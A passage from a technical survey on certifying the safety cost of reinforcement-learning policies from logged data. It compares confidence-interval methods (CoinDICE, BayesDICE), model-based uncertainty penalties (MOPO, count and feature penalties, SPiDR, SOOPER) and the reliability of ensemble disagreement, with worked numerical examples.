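2. Compute each transition's contribution ℓᵢ to the Lagrangian.
3. Adjust Q to lower the weighted average of the contributions, and ω to raise it.
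4. Make each weight proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), choosing λ so that the weights reach the edge of the ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values settle, then divide the weighted average by 1 − γ.

### Choosing the radius

For a simple average, the reweighting that maximizes estimated cost raises the estimate by √ξ standard errors, as long as no weight would have to be negative. The radius ξ is therefore the square of the usual multiplier, which gives 1.96² = 3.84 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645² = 2.71 for a one-sided 95% bound. These are the 95% and 90% quantiles of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The one-sided bound uses the 90% quantile because it is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval, which misses 5% of the time on each side.

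Dai and colleagues prove that the same radii work for the full problem. As the logs grow, the interval's coverage converges to the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom is at most ξ. They assume independent transitions, bounded density ratios that belong to the chosen function class, and a unique solution to the Lagrangian. Under existing results for empirical likelihood, the chi-square variable would have had roughly one degree of freedom per constraint. With 100 constraints, its 95% quantile is 124, and the interval would be almost six times as wide as with one degree of freedom.

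They also prove a finite-sample version for the chi-square divergence. It widens the interval slightly at both ends and guarantees coverage of at least

1 − 12 exp( c₁ + 2(d_ω + d_Q − 1) log n − ξ/18 ),

where d_ω and d_Q measure the complexity of the two function classes and c₁ depends on them. Suppose both have the lowest complexity, 1, and an unspecified constant within c₁ is zero. With 10,000 transitions, 95% coverage then needs a radius of about 450, for an interval roughly 11 times as wide as the asymptotic one. Neural networks have far higher complexity. Dai and colleagues call this version conservative and used the asymptotic radius in all their tests.

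The asymptotic theorem requires Q to be linear in features fixed in advance. Dai and colleagues note that if a neural network learns its features during the optimisation, the theorem's conditions no longer hold and only the finite-sample result applies.

### Costs that the logs don't contain

Reweighting can't add an event that isn't in the logged data. If none of the 100 braking episodes had contained a skid, every set of weights would give a cost of zero, so the upper bound would also be zero. An exact binomial calculation would put the 95% upper bound on the skid rate at 3%, which makes the upper bound on the cost 1.5.

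Distribution correction also needs the logs to include everything the target policy does. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) still lists this as an assumption. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to zero wherever the logging policy never goes, which keeps a learned policy within the data. In a cost estimate, the same convention would assign zero cost to everything outside the data.

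How CoinDICE treats state-action pairs missing from the logs depends on how the evaluator enters the costs. If Q is a lookup table, no constraint applies to these pairs, so the minimisation over Q pushes their values as low as possible. This is cautious when the values are rewards, but dangerous when they are costs, because it makes missing actions look better than they may be. Converting costs into rewards, as in the opening section, makes the method treat missing actions as those with the highest cost.

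But the conversion also reverses the direction of another error. With many states, CoinDICE enforces the flow identity only for a limited set of features. Loosening the constraints on a maximum can only raise it, so this approximation makes the estimated value too high. Dai and colleagues show that the excess per step is at most twice the largest error of the best linear fit to the true Q-function. With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 0.1, the discounted total could be too high by 20. That error is on the safe side when costs are entered directly, but with converted costs it understates the policy's cost by up to 20. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether thin data or poor features are the greater risk.

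### Bandit, FrozenLake, Taxi and Reacher

In each setting, Dai and colleagues measured coverage over 200 random datasets at several confidence levels. They compared CoinDICE with three intervals based on stepwise importance weighting: Student's t, a bootstrap and a concentration inequality.

The simplest test was a bandit (a one-step task) with two actions. The target policy chose the better action 95% of the time and the logging policy 55% of the time. CoinDICE's coverage was close to the stated level and its intervals were especially narrow. Student's t and bootstrap intervals also had nearly correct coverage, but did worse with little data.

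FrozenLake used the same kind of noisy logging policy as in Kostrikov and Nachum's tests. Taxi has 2,000 states. The researchers made both tasks endless by moving the agent to a random state whenever an episode ended. Logged episodes were 100 steps long in FrozenLake and 500 in Taxi. CoinDICE again had more accurate coverage and narrower intervals than the alternatives. The alternatives lost more accuracy than they had in the bandit. The results appear as curves, without exact rates, and cover only two-sided intervals.

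For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Dai and colleagues used a small neural network and 25 logged episodes of 100 steps. To allow for the network's approximation error, they compared the intervals with the median estimate from a large ensemble of networks trained on the logged data, not with the policy's true value. For the importance-weighting methods, they compared the intervals with the median of many importance-weighted estimates.

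This test measures whether an interval contains the value that similar networks tend to produce. It doesn't measure misspecification bias or the effect of missing data, because the ensemble shares both problems. If the networks estimate a policy's cost at about 20 and the true cost is 26, an interval from 18 to 22 counts as a success, even though it would lead an evaluator with a budget of 25 to certify an over-budget policy.

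Even by this easier standard, CoinDICE's coverage was worse on Reacher than on the other tasks, though still better than that of the importance-weighting methods. Dai and colleagues think the optimisation probably did not reach the exact solution.

### Are logged transitions independent enough?

Consecutive transitions in an episode are related, while the asymptotic theorem assumes that they aren't. Dai and colleagues remark that their results may extend to processes that mix fast, in which the current state soon has little to do with earlier ones. Shi and colleagues object that the chi-square radius would still be wrong. For the average of a dependent sequence, the radius has to be larger by a factor of

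1 + 2 · Σₖ (correlation between terms k steps apart).

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring steps and halves with each further step. The correlations add up to 1, so the factor is 3. A 95% upper bound that uses 2.71 instead of 8.1 then holds only 83% of the time. This sequence mixes quickly, with a correlation of about 0.001 after ten steps, so even fast mixing is not enough to justify the usual radius.

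Shi and colleagues included CoinDICE in the CartPole and diabetes experiments described earlier. It had the narrowest intervals of any method, but its coverage was well below the stated level in every setting. They found it sensitive to its hyperparameters and tuned it intensively, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the low coverage.

They attribute the failure to dependence, arguing that CoinDICE averages weighted rewards, which are positively correlated over time. Dai and colleagues' proof suggests that this may be only part of the reason. It shows that in large samples the estimate varies like the average of the full Lagrangian contributions, which contain Bellman errors instead of raw rewards. If the Q-function is right and the recorded state is complete, Bellman errors from different steps are uncorrelated, as they are in fitted Q-evaluation. Dependence would then do little harm except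 through the starting states, because 20 logged episodes supply only 20 of them, however many transitions there are.

A wrong Q-function would bias the estimate and bring back the correlation. An optimisation that stops early could do the same, and the experiments don't separate these causes. Reweighting whole episodes, much as Hao and colleagues resample them, might reduce the dependence but wouldn't remove the bias, and 20 episodes would leave very little to reweight.

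### Checking a learned ratio

More recent work suggests that the ratio is often a weak point. Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *AVG-DICE* that existing estimators often rely on computationally heavy optimisation and have difficulty outperforming simpler baselines. Their alternative averages discounted importance ratios and uses regression to generalise across states. It was at least as accurate as the leading methods on simulated robots, and sometimes far more accurate. But its best settings varied substantially with the discount factor, and an evaluator who has only logs can't tune an estimator against the true cost.

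The flow identity can partly check the fitted ratio. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts transitions into bins by their fitted ratio and tests on separate data whether the identity holds for each bin. In the robot example, suppose the fitted ratio in the hazardous zone is 2 instead of the true value of 3, and the zone forms its own bin. Weighted visits to the zone then make up 6% of the total, while weighted arrivals make up about 9%, so the check detects the error. It can miss errors that cancel within a bin, such as when two hazards both have a fitted ratio of 4 but their true ratios are 2 and 6.

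### A probability distribution over density ratios

*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesDICE, which aims to estimate a posterior, a probability distribution that combines a prior belief about the density ratios with the evidence in the logs. Bayesian methods normally do this with a likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible value of the unknown. Density ratios have no convenient likelihood, so BayesDICE uses a loss, ℓ(ω), that measures how badly a candidate ratio violates the flow identity on the logged data.

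The ideal posterior would stay close to the prior while giving high probability to ratios with a loss below some tolerance ε. Yang and colleagues replace that probability with a simpler bound and minimise

KL(q ‖ prior) + (λ/ε) · E_q[ ℓ(ω) ]

over distributions q, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ sets the importance of fitting the data. Without restrictions on q, the solution is proportional to

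prior(ω) · exp( −(λ/ε) · ℓ(ω) ).

In practice, q is restricted to normal distributions whose means come from a neural network. To get a distribution for the policy's cost, the evaluator draws many ratios from q, averages the logged costs using each draw as the weights, and divides each average by 1 − γ. The 95% upper bound is the value that 5% of the results exceed.

The constant λ/ε largely determines the width of this distribution. Near the best fit the loss is roughly quadratic, so with a flat prior, quadrupling λ/ε halves the spread. A true likelihood would set this scale and count each observation separately, so the evidence would grow with the size of the logs. The loss here uses averages, so λ/ε has to grow with the number of transitions for the spread to shrink at the right rate.

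The distribution also omits some uncertainty, because each draw changes the ratios but keeps the logged costs. If every logged cost is zero, every draw gives a policy cost of zero, so the upper bound is also zero.

### When a credible interval has the stated coverage

A 95% credible interval is computed from a posterior and contains the true value with 95% probability, given the logs and the prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value for 95% of repeated datasets, whatever that value is. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that credible intervals don't in general guarantee this coverage, and that where they do, the guarantee is typically asymptotic. If true values were drawn from the prior, 95% credible intervals would cover them 95% of the time on average, but coverage could still be poor for a particular true value.

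The two kinds of interval agree when the likelihood is correct and smooth, the prior doesn't rule out the true value, and there are enough data to outweigh the prior. With a flat prior, they can agree with much less data. For example, if 100 logged episodes contain no accidents, the 95% upper credible bound on the accident rate is 2.9% and the exact confidence bound is 3.0%.

An optimistic prior can delay agreement for a long time. Suppose the true accident rate is 1% and the prior carries about as much weight as 1,000 accident-free episodes. The table shows how often the 95% credible bound is at or above the true rate.

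| Logged episodes | Actual coverage of the "95%" credible bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 94% |

With 100 episodes, the bound reaches 1% only if the logs happen to contain at least six accidents.

More data don't help if the fitted model is biased. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) tested credible bands for one-step causal effects, using a Bayesian model built from regression trees. When the bands relied on the model's predictions alone, their coverage fell from 87% with 500 observations to 75% with 5,000. A correction closely related to the doubly robust one raised coverage to 97% with 500 observations and 95% with 5,000.

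BayesDICE has no ordinary likelihood, so the standard theorems on agreement don't apply to it directly, and the evidence for its coverage is experimental. Yang and colleagues tested it on the same four tasks as CoinDICE, again with 200 datasets per setting. They report that coverage closely followed the stated level on all four tasks and that the intervals stayed narrow. Like Dai and colleagues, they published curves instead of exact rates. They compared BayesDICE with importance-weighting intervals and a Bayesian Q-network but not with CoinDICE, so the tests don't show whether it is better than CoinDICE.

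### Using the posterior to rank policies

Yang and colleagues designed BayesDICE mainly for choosing among policies. Their procedure repeatedly draws a value for every candidate from its posterior and scores each possible ranking against those values, then picks the ranking with the best average score. The user chooses the score, such as the share of the truly best k policies that are ranked in the top k, or the difference in value between the best policy overall and the best one selected.

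The experiments tested this with five policies each in the bandit and Reacher, which meant comparing 120 rankings. The best results came from matching the ranking procedure to the score later used to evaluate the ranking. Ranking by a lower confidence bound on reward, the usual cautious choice, almost always did worse than ranking by the mean.

That result doesn't count against using a cautious bound for certification. Suppose policy A has an estimated cost of 20 with a standard deviation of 1, and policy B has an estimated cost of 17 with a standard deviation of 5. Ranking by the mean puts B first, and if the two errors are independent and normal, B has the lower true cost with 72% probability. But the 95% upper bounds are 21.6 for A and 25.2 for B, so only A can be certified to stay within a cost limit of 25.

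The procedure also assumes that the posteriors of different policies are independent, although all of them are computed from the same logs. Suppose two policies have estimated costs that differ by 1, each with a standard deviation of 2. The policy with the lower estimate has the lower true cost with 64% probability if the errors are independent, and 87% if their correlation is 0.9.

*Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) avoids this assumption for one-step problems. It replaces the missing ordinary likelihood with an empirical one and derives a joint posterior for several policies. An evaluator can then compute the probability that a new policy beats the old one by a chosen margin, accounting for the errors the two estimates share. The likelihood also sets the width of the posterior, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a constant like λ/ε.

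## How does a penalty for uncertainty turn an estimate into an upper bound?

A penalty method builds up its margin step by step, whereas the intervals described so far put a single margin around a finished estimate. The evaluator simulates the target policy in a learned model and adds a penalty at every step where the model may be wrong. The upper bound is the sum of the simulated costs and the penalties. If the penalties are large enough, they cover misspecification bias as well as sampling noise.

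### Replacing real steps with simulated ones

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses an identity that traces the whole error of a model-based estimate to errors in single steps. The paper states the identity for rewards, but it also holds for costs.

Let Wⱼ be the target policy's expected cost when the first j transitions of an episode come from the model and the rest come from the real environment. W₀ is the true policy cost J_c, because every transition is real. As j grows, Wⱼ approaches the model's estimate Ĵ_c. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only in whether transition j + 1 comes from the real environment or the model.

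Let V(s) be the true expected discounted cost of following the target policy from state s. Replacing the transition after (s, a) changes the expected later cost by

G(s, a) = E_model[ V(s′) ] − E_real[ V(s′) ].

Adding up all the replacements gives

Ĵ_c − J_c = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ · E_model[ G(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The evaluator can simulate those visits, so the identity needs no density ratio. But G is unknown, because it depends on the real transitions and the true V.

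In the earlier braking example, the model predicted a 10% chance of a skid when the true chance was 20%, so G = (0.1 − 0.2) × 50 = −5 for each hard braking. If an episode contains two of them and there is no discounting, the model's estimate is 10 below the true cost of 20.

### The condition behind the guarantee

Suppose the evaluator replaces the cost c with a penalised cost c + u, where u is the uncertainty penalty, and computes

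U = Σₜ γᵗ · E_model[ c(sₜ, aₜ) + u(sₜ, aₜ) ].

By the identity, U is at least J_c if u(s, a) ≥ −γG(s, a) at every state and action the policy visits in the model. Only steps with negative G need a penalty, because there the real next state leads to higher cost than the simulated one. An evaluator rarely knows the sign of G, so Yu and colleagues require the penalty to be at least γ|G|. Under this stronger condition, U exceeds the true cost by at most twice the total penalty.

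The inequality involves no probability. If a procedure sets penalties that meet the condition everywhere with probability 95%, then U is a 95% upper bound. If the penalties are too small, simulating more episodes won't correct them.

A single penalty may have to account for all the later effects of one wrongly predicted step. Suppose a model predicts that an action always keeps a swimmer in a safe state, where the expected later cost is 20. In reality, the current has a 30% chance of carrying the swimmer to a hazard, where the expected later cost is 100. The simulated swimmer never reaches the hazard, so no penalty can be added there. With γ = 0.99, the penalty in the safe state must therefore be at least 0.99 × 0.3 × (100 − 20), or about 24, each time the swimmer takes that action.

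If the evaluator also has to learn the cost function, u must cover the error in the predicted cost as well.

### A margin larger than the largest possible cost

To compute a penalty, the evaluator needs a limit on G that doesn't involve the unknown V. One option uses the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If costs lie between 0 and c_max, V lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), so

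|G(s, a)| ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) · TV(model, real).

This formula is correct as written for non-negative costs. Yu and colleagues state it for rewards that may be negative, where it needs an extra factor of 2.

With γ = 0.99 and per-step costs between 0 and 1, a policy's total discounted cost is at most 100. If the model's total-variation error is at most 0.02 at every step, then |G| is at most 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the penalty is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 per step. Over a discounted episode, the penalties add up to 1.98/(1 − 0.99) = 198. The bound would be useless even if the model's estimate were zero, because 198 is almost twice the largest possible cost.

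Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this margin is so large. The usual argument lets the model misplace another 2% of the probability at each step, which exceeds 100% after 50 steps. They instead track how much the real and simulated state distributions overlap. At least 98% of the overlap survives each step, so the error can never exceed the whole distribution. Their limit on the error is

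c_max · [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − TV)) ],

which is 66.4 in this example.

No smaller limit is possible without further information. Lobel and Parr show this with a state that costs 1 per step and that the agent never leaves. The model gives the agent a 2% chance per step of moving to a state that costs nothing. The true cost is 100 and the model's estimate is 33.6, so the error is 66.4, which equals the limit.

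In this example, knowing where the model is wrong also makes the bound tighter. If the penalty of 1.98 applies only in the costly state, the penalised cost there is 2.98 per step, and the simulated total is 2.98 × 33.6 = 100, which matches the true cost. If the penalty applies in both states, the total is 232.

Neither formula helps much when the evaluator has only a uniform limit on the model's error. To keep the margin below 5, the total-variation error would have to be at most about 0.0005 per step under either formula.

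If V changes smoothly with the state, the penalty can use distance instead of probability. Suppose V changes by at most 2 per metre and a deterministic model misplaces a robot by at most 0.1 metres. Then |G| is at most 0.2, and the total margin is about 20. Yu and colleagues note that evaluators generally can't verify a limit on how fast V changes. With a collision cost, V may rise very steeply near an obstacle.

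### Penalties that evaluators can compute

The true error of a learned model is unknown, so practical methods use a substitute. The table shows the main substitutes in terms of cost. In the first two rows, μᵢ is the next state that network i predicts, μ̄ is the average prediction, and Σᵢ describes the noise that network i predicts around μᵢ.

| Penalty | Charge at (s, a) | What a proof of the bound needs |
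|---|---|---|
| Predicted noise | λ · maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖ | No general proof |
| Ensemble disagreement | λ · maxᵢ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖ | No general proof |
| Unknown-region cut-off | End the episode and charge c_max/(1 − γ) | A reliable detector of large errors, and a margin for small ones |
| Visit counts | λ / √n(s, a) | Finitely many states and actions, independent transitions, a large enough λ |
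| Feature covariance | β · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ) | Transitions and costs linear in known features, a large enough β |

MOPO's main version penalises predicted noise, although it is often described as penalising ensemble disagreement. The two can differ greatly. For example, a fair coin flip gets a large noise penalty even after a million observations, when the model's estimate of the odds is almost exact. Yu and colleagues write that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave the user to choose the penalty weight λ.

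The noise penalty and the ensemble-disagreement penalty were compared on tasks that took simulated robots beyond the behavior in their logs. In one task, a robot had to jump using logs of running. The policy trained with the noise penalty scored 4,017, compared with 3,577 for ensemble disagreement and −981 for no penalty. A policy trained with a penalty based on the model's true prediction error scored 3,819, less than the one trained with the noise penalty. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a penalty is large enough to give a bound.

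### Choosing the weight

Yu and colleagues say that λ should be larger if the substitute underestimates the true error and smaller if it overestimates it, but an evaluator who knew which was true would have little need for the substitute. In practice, researchers choose the λ that gives good policies. This loses the guarantee because they choose λ without reference to G.

Suppose the model's estimate is 15 and the discounted ensemble disagreement over an episode adds up to 4. With λ = 2 the "bound" is 23, and with λ = 3 it is 27, so whether the policy meets a budget of 25 depends on the weight λ.

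A penalty weight that suits one task may not suit another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) multiplies ensemble disagreement by a weight and subtracts the result from estimated rewards. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking task, but from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task. Upadhyay therefore sets the weight separately for each task.

### Cutting off unknown regions

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A simulated episode ends with a large penalty when it reaches an unknown pair. In practice, the method treats a pair as unknown when the models in an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold.

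For a cost, the safe value to assign at the cut-off is the largest possible remaining cost, which is 100 in the example above. If 10% of simulated episodes reach the unknown region at step 100, this adds 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100, or about 3.7, to the bound.

The cut-off doesn't cover errors inside the known region. If the total-variation error there can be as large as 0.02, the proof still needs the penalty of 1.98 per step. The detector also has to find every larger error, which a threshold on ensemble disagreement can't guarantee.

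Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That advantage disappears when the outcome of an action is completely unknown. A penalty with a guarantee would then have to add up to 99 for the action, on top of the later simulated costs, whereas the cut-off assigns 100 and ends the simulation. *MOPO* penalizes such actions less because it uses a smaller weight, which no proof supports. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related cut-off, based on ensemble disagreement, to identify the states and actions where the model is accurate enough.

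### Counting visits

With a lookup table, a count-based penalty has a simple proof. The model's prediction of the expected later cost is the average of V over the n next states in the logs. V is a fixed function that doesn't depend on the logs, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of this average. If there are K pairs of states and actions, the penalty

u(s, a) = γ · c_max/(1 − γ) · √( log(K/δ) / (2n(s, a)) )

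is large enough at all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the transitions are independent. A pair with no visits gets the largest possible charge, so this penalty responds directly to missing data.

This certainty requires a very large margin. With 1,000 pairs, γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, a pair with 10,000 visits has a penalty of 2.2. If every pair had that many visits, the total margin would be about 220. Reducing it to 5 would take about 19 million visits to each pair.

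### Measuring unfamiliar directions

Counts are useless when almost every state is new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) instead measure how well the logs cover the features φ of a state and action. Their measure is φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged transitions plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. If each feature marks a single state and action, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is roughly 1/n(s, a), so the covariance penalty becomes the count-based one.

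In the earlier example, cost is linear in a car's speed. Suppose the features are a constant and the speed, and the log has 50 transitions at 30 km/h and 50 at 50 km/h. Without the small identity term, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is 0.10 at 40 km/h, 0.14 at 50 and 0.32 at 70. The penalty is therefore about three times as large at 70 as at 40, whereas a count-based penalty would treat both speeds as completely unknown.

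The proof applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which the expected cost and the probability of every next state are linear in the features, though real environments are rarely exactly linear. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) uses Jin, Yang and Wang's result to show that, with a suitable weight, the covariance penalty satisfies *MOPO*'s condition for these linear processes.

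An analysis of the online setting, *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives an idea of what a wrong linear model adds. The usual weight β is proportional to the number of features d times the number of steps in an episode, with a logarithmic factor. Misspecification adds a term

√d · √( Σᵢ εᵢ² ) · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

where εᵢ is the linear model's error on logged transition i. In the car example, if every εᵢ equals ε, the extra term at 70 km/h is about 4.5ε. It stays at 4.5ε when the number of logs at both speeds doubles, because the sum of errors grows as fast as φᵀΛ⁻¹φ shrinks. The logs may give no indication of ε at 70 km/h, since a line fits data at two speeds perfectly.

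### What measures of data support capture

A measure of data support summarises how informative the logs are about a whole policy. The crudest is the largest density ratio. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a more precise measure for linear Q-functions. They study LSTDQ, which solves directly for the Q-function that linear FQE approaches by repeated regression. Leaving out a constant and terms that fade faster, they prove that its error is at most

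c_max/(1 − γ)² · √( C · log(1/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of logged transitions and C measures data support.

With a lookup table, C is the average squared density ratio over the logs. It equals 1 when the target policy's visits match the logs. In the earlier doubly robust example, where the density ratio is 50 on 1% of the logs, C is about 25, which agrees with the fivefold rise in the standard error.

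This result also shows why per-step penalties are so conservative. They allow for the largest error at every state and action, all in the same direction, whereas for one fixed policy, errors from separate transitions partly cancel. If the target policy and the logs visit 1,000 state-action pairs equally often, the count-based penalties add up to about √1,000, or 32, times the limit that Amortila and colleagues derive, ignoring logarithmic factors. Amortila and colleagues make the same point about linear features, where margins that hold for every direction at once usually include a factor of √d that isn't needed to estimate a single policy's value.

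If the linear functions also satisfy policy completeness, only the target policy's average feature vector matters. In the car example, C is

1 + (average speed − 40)²/100,

where the average is over the target policy's discounted visits. A policy that spends half its time at 10 km/h and half at 70 has C = 1, although the logs contain neither speed. A policy that always drives at 70 has C = 10.

Without completeness, C describes how the average features would evolve under the best linear prediction of the next features. That prediction may be unrealistic. Suppose the fitted rule increases speed by 2% per step and γ is 0.99. The discounted speed then grows by a factor of 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 per step, so its sum diverges even if no real car accelerates this way. The logs could therefore give the linear method poor support even if they cover every real speed well.

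Amortila and colleagues assume throughout that the true Q-function is linear in the features, so a good value of C does not rule out misspecification. If accidents become much more likely above 60 km/h, the policy that alternates between 10 and 70 km/h still has C = 1, but the linear estimate can be badly wrong.

### Adding disagreement to a safety cost

Recent safe reinforcement learning methods apply penalties directly to costs. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, train robot policies in randomised simulators and want them to stay within a cost budget on real hardware. Their data come from simulators instead of logs, but the argument is the same. They assume that V changes at a limited rate L and prove that the real policy cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

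γL/(1 − γ) · (average distance between simulated and real next-state distributions).

The method then adds a penalty to the cost of each step, based on the largest such distance over all the simulators. Any policy whose penalised cost is within budget is provably within budget in reality. The per-step penalty keeps the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is unnecessary if the penalised costs are summed over the episode. Keeping it makes the bound looser but still valid.

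Since the distance to reality is unknown, the algorithm uses λ times the variance of the simulators' next-state predictions as its penalty. For a bounded mismatch, As and colleagues show that this penalty is large enough with a suitable λ. Finding that λ is difficult, partly because variance and distance scale differently. If all the predictions and the real outcome move ten times closer together, the distance falls by a factor of 10 but the variance by a factor of 100. A λ just large enough for big disagreements would then be too small for minor ones.

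In hardware tests, the method stayed within budget on a small race car and a four-legged robot. Ordinary training in randomised simulators met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real robots. The method also met the budget in six simulated tasks with altered dynamics, and in a separate test on three tasks it did so whenever it used at least eight simulators to compute the penalty. These results show that the policies were safe enough, but they don't measure how often the bound holds. If the penalised estimate is 18, the true cost is 22 and the budget is 25, the policy is within budget although the bound has failed.

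*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalised cost while a robot is learning. At each step, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to an upper bound on the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following a cautious backup policy. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over. To compute the bound, SOOPER adds λ‖σ(s, a)‖ to the cost of each simulated step, where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state.

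They prove that every episode's policy stays within budget with probability at least 1 − δ if

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) · β / σ_noise.

Here C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost and a constant that limits the model's prior uncertainty, d is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the model's confidence bands, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. The proof also assumes normally distributed noise, smooth dynamics with known limits, confidence bands that contain the true dynamics, and a safe backup policy.

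With γ = 0.99, C̄ = 1, d = 4, β = 3 and noise of 0.1, λ is 8,910. To keep the total margin below 5, the average uncertainty would have to be below about 0.000006, roughly 1/18,000 of the noise. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues use the spread of a neural-network ensemble as σ, but the theorem doesn't show that this spread is large enough to guarantee an upper bound. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks with altered dynamics. On a real race car, it roughly doubled the backup policy's reward while staying within budget.

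*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty penalties are often too conservative. Its method draws M complete models and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in each one. A per-step penalty assumes the worst at every step, whereas each sampled model has one consistent set of errors, which can partly cancel.

The safety proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to reality everywhere. For a Gaussian process, a standard probabilistic model of an unknown function, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

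M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −d(B²/2 + φ) ) ),

where B limits how far the true dynamics differ from the prior model and φ grows as the required closeness increases. With d = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, M is about 490,000. With 45 state variables, the size of the observation in their race-car test, it would be about 10⁵⁹.

Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. In two simulated tasks with Gaussian processes, their method stayed within budget throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. For the race car, they used a neural-network ensemble, to which the proof doesn't apply. Over three training runs, their method kept the car within budget and had lower costs than a version that used the ensemble's average.

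An even simpler approach takes the highest prediction from several cost critics, which are learned estimates of future cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with four critics and calls it a "deployment-time heuristic". If each critic were equally likely to predict too high or too low, the highest of the four predictions would be too low one time in 16 if their errors were independent, but half the time if their errors were identical.

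## Does ensemble disagreement track the true error in cost?

Taking the highest of several predicted costs gives a useful bound only if the models make different mistakes, and penalties based on ensemble disagreement depend on the same condition. Researchers can test this condition in simulators and on held-out data, where they know the actual outcomes.

### What makes the members differ

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same logs. The networks start from different random weights and usually process the transitions in different orders. Some versions also train each network on its own resample of the data.

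Without resampling, the ensemble's spread measures how much the result depends on randomness in training, whereas a bootstrap measures the effect of sampling noise in the logs. In the earlier braking example, five models that estimate the skid rate by counting would all give a cost of 5, so their spread would be zero. The bootstrap's upper bound was 7.5.

Neural networks rarely agree so exactly, but nothing guarantees that their spread matches the sampling noise in the logs. Kostrikov and Nachum point out that learning algorithms inspired by the bootstrap usually omit both the resampling and the bias correction, so bootstrap theory doesn't apply to them. The naive ensembles they tested gave poor intervals, though they published no coverage figures.

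### Errors that leave no spread

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, split a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the randomness of the outcome itself, variance is how much predictions change between datasets and training runs, and bias is the error that remains after averaging over both. Disagreement can estimate only the variance, and a deep ensemble trained on one dataset captures only the part of it that comes from differences between training runs.

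In their demonstration, networks had to learn a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region, where the data had almost no noise. Regularisation caused the networks to make a systematic error there, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed low and the networks' estimate of the noise rose instead.

*JUCAL* (2026) accepts that an overly restricted model class causes this confusion, but argues that it disappears once the models are expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues in effect reply that expressiveness removes only one source of bias, because finite data and regularisation cause bias even when the model class contains the true function. A network that can represent a sudden jump in accident risk at 60 km/h may still learn a gentle rise if the logs contain few accidents, and the other ensemble members may do the same.

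The networks can also agree when a hazard is absent from the logs. They may all predict zero cost at a cliff edge that the logging policy avoided, and resampling the logs wouldn't change that.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks on a change absent from their training data. The networks used features from a fixed image encoder to predict the result of pushing a T-shaped block. When the researchers made the simulated floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

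The networks received three recent images, so they could in principle have detected how the block was sliding. Khan and Šiljak altered these inputs and found that the networks didn't use the block's response to earlier pushes. They conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't fix this, since none of its members would represent the change.

Members can also disagree about the next state without disagreeing about its cost. Suppose five models predict that a robot will stop between 8 and 12 cm before an edge, so all five predict a cost of zero, but the robot stops 5 cm past the edge.

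### If the truth were one more member

There is an ideal case in which the highest prediction has known coverage. Suppose the true cost and the N predicted costs are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the N + 1 values is equally likely. The true cost is then the largest with probability 1/(N + 1), so the highest prediction is a valid upper bound with probability

N/(N + 1).

This is 83% for five members, and 95% coverage takes 19. The calculation doesn't require normal errors or a large dataset.

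Exchangeability would hold if the members were independent draws from a correct posterior, because the real environment would then be another draw from it. Trained networks aren't draws of this kind. They share an architecture, a loss function and a training method that had no part in producing the environment.

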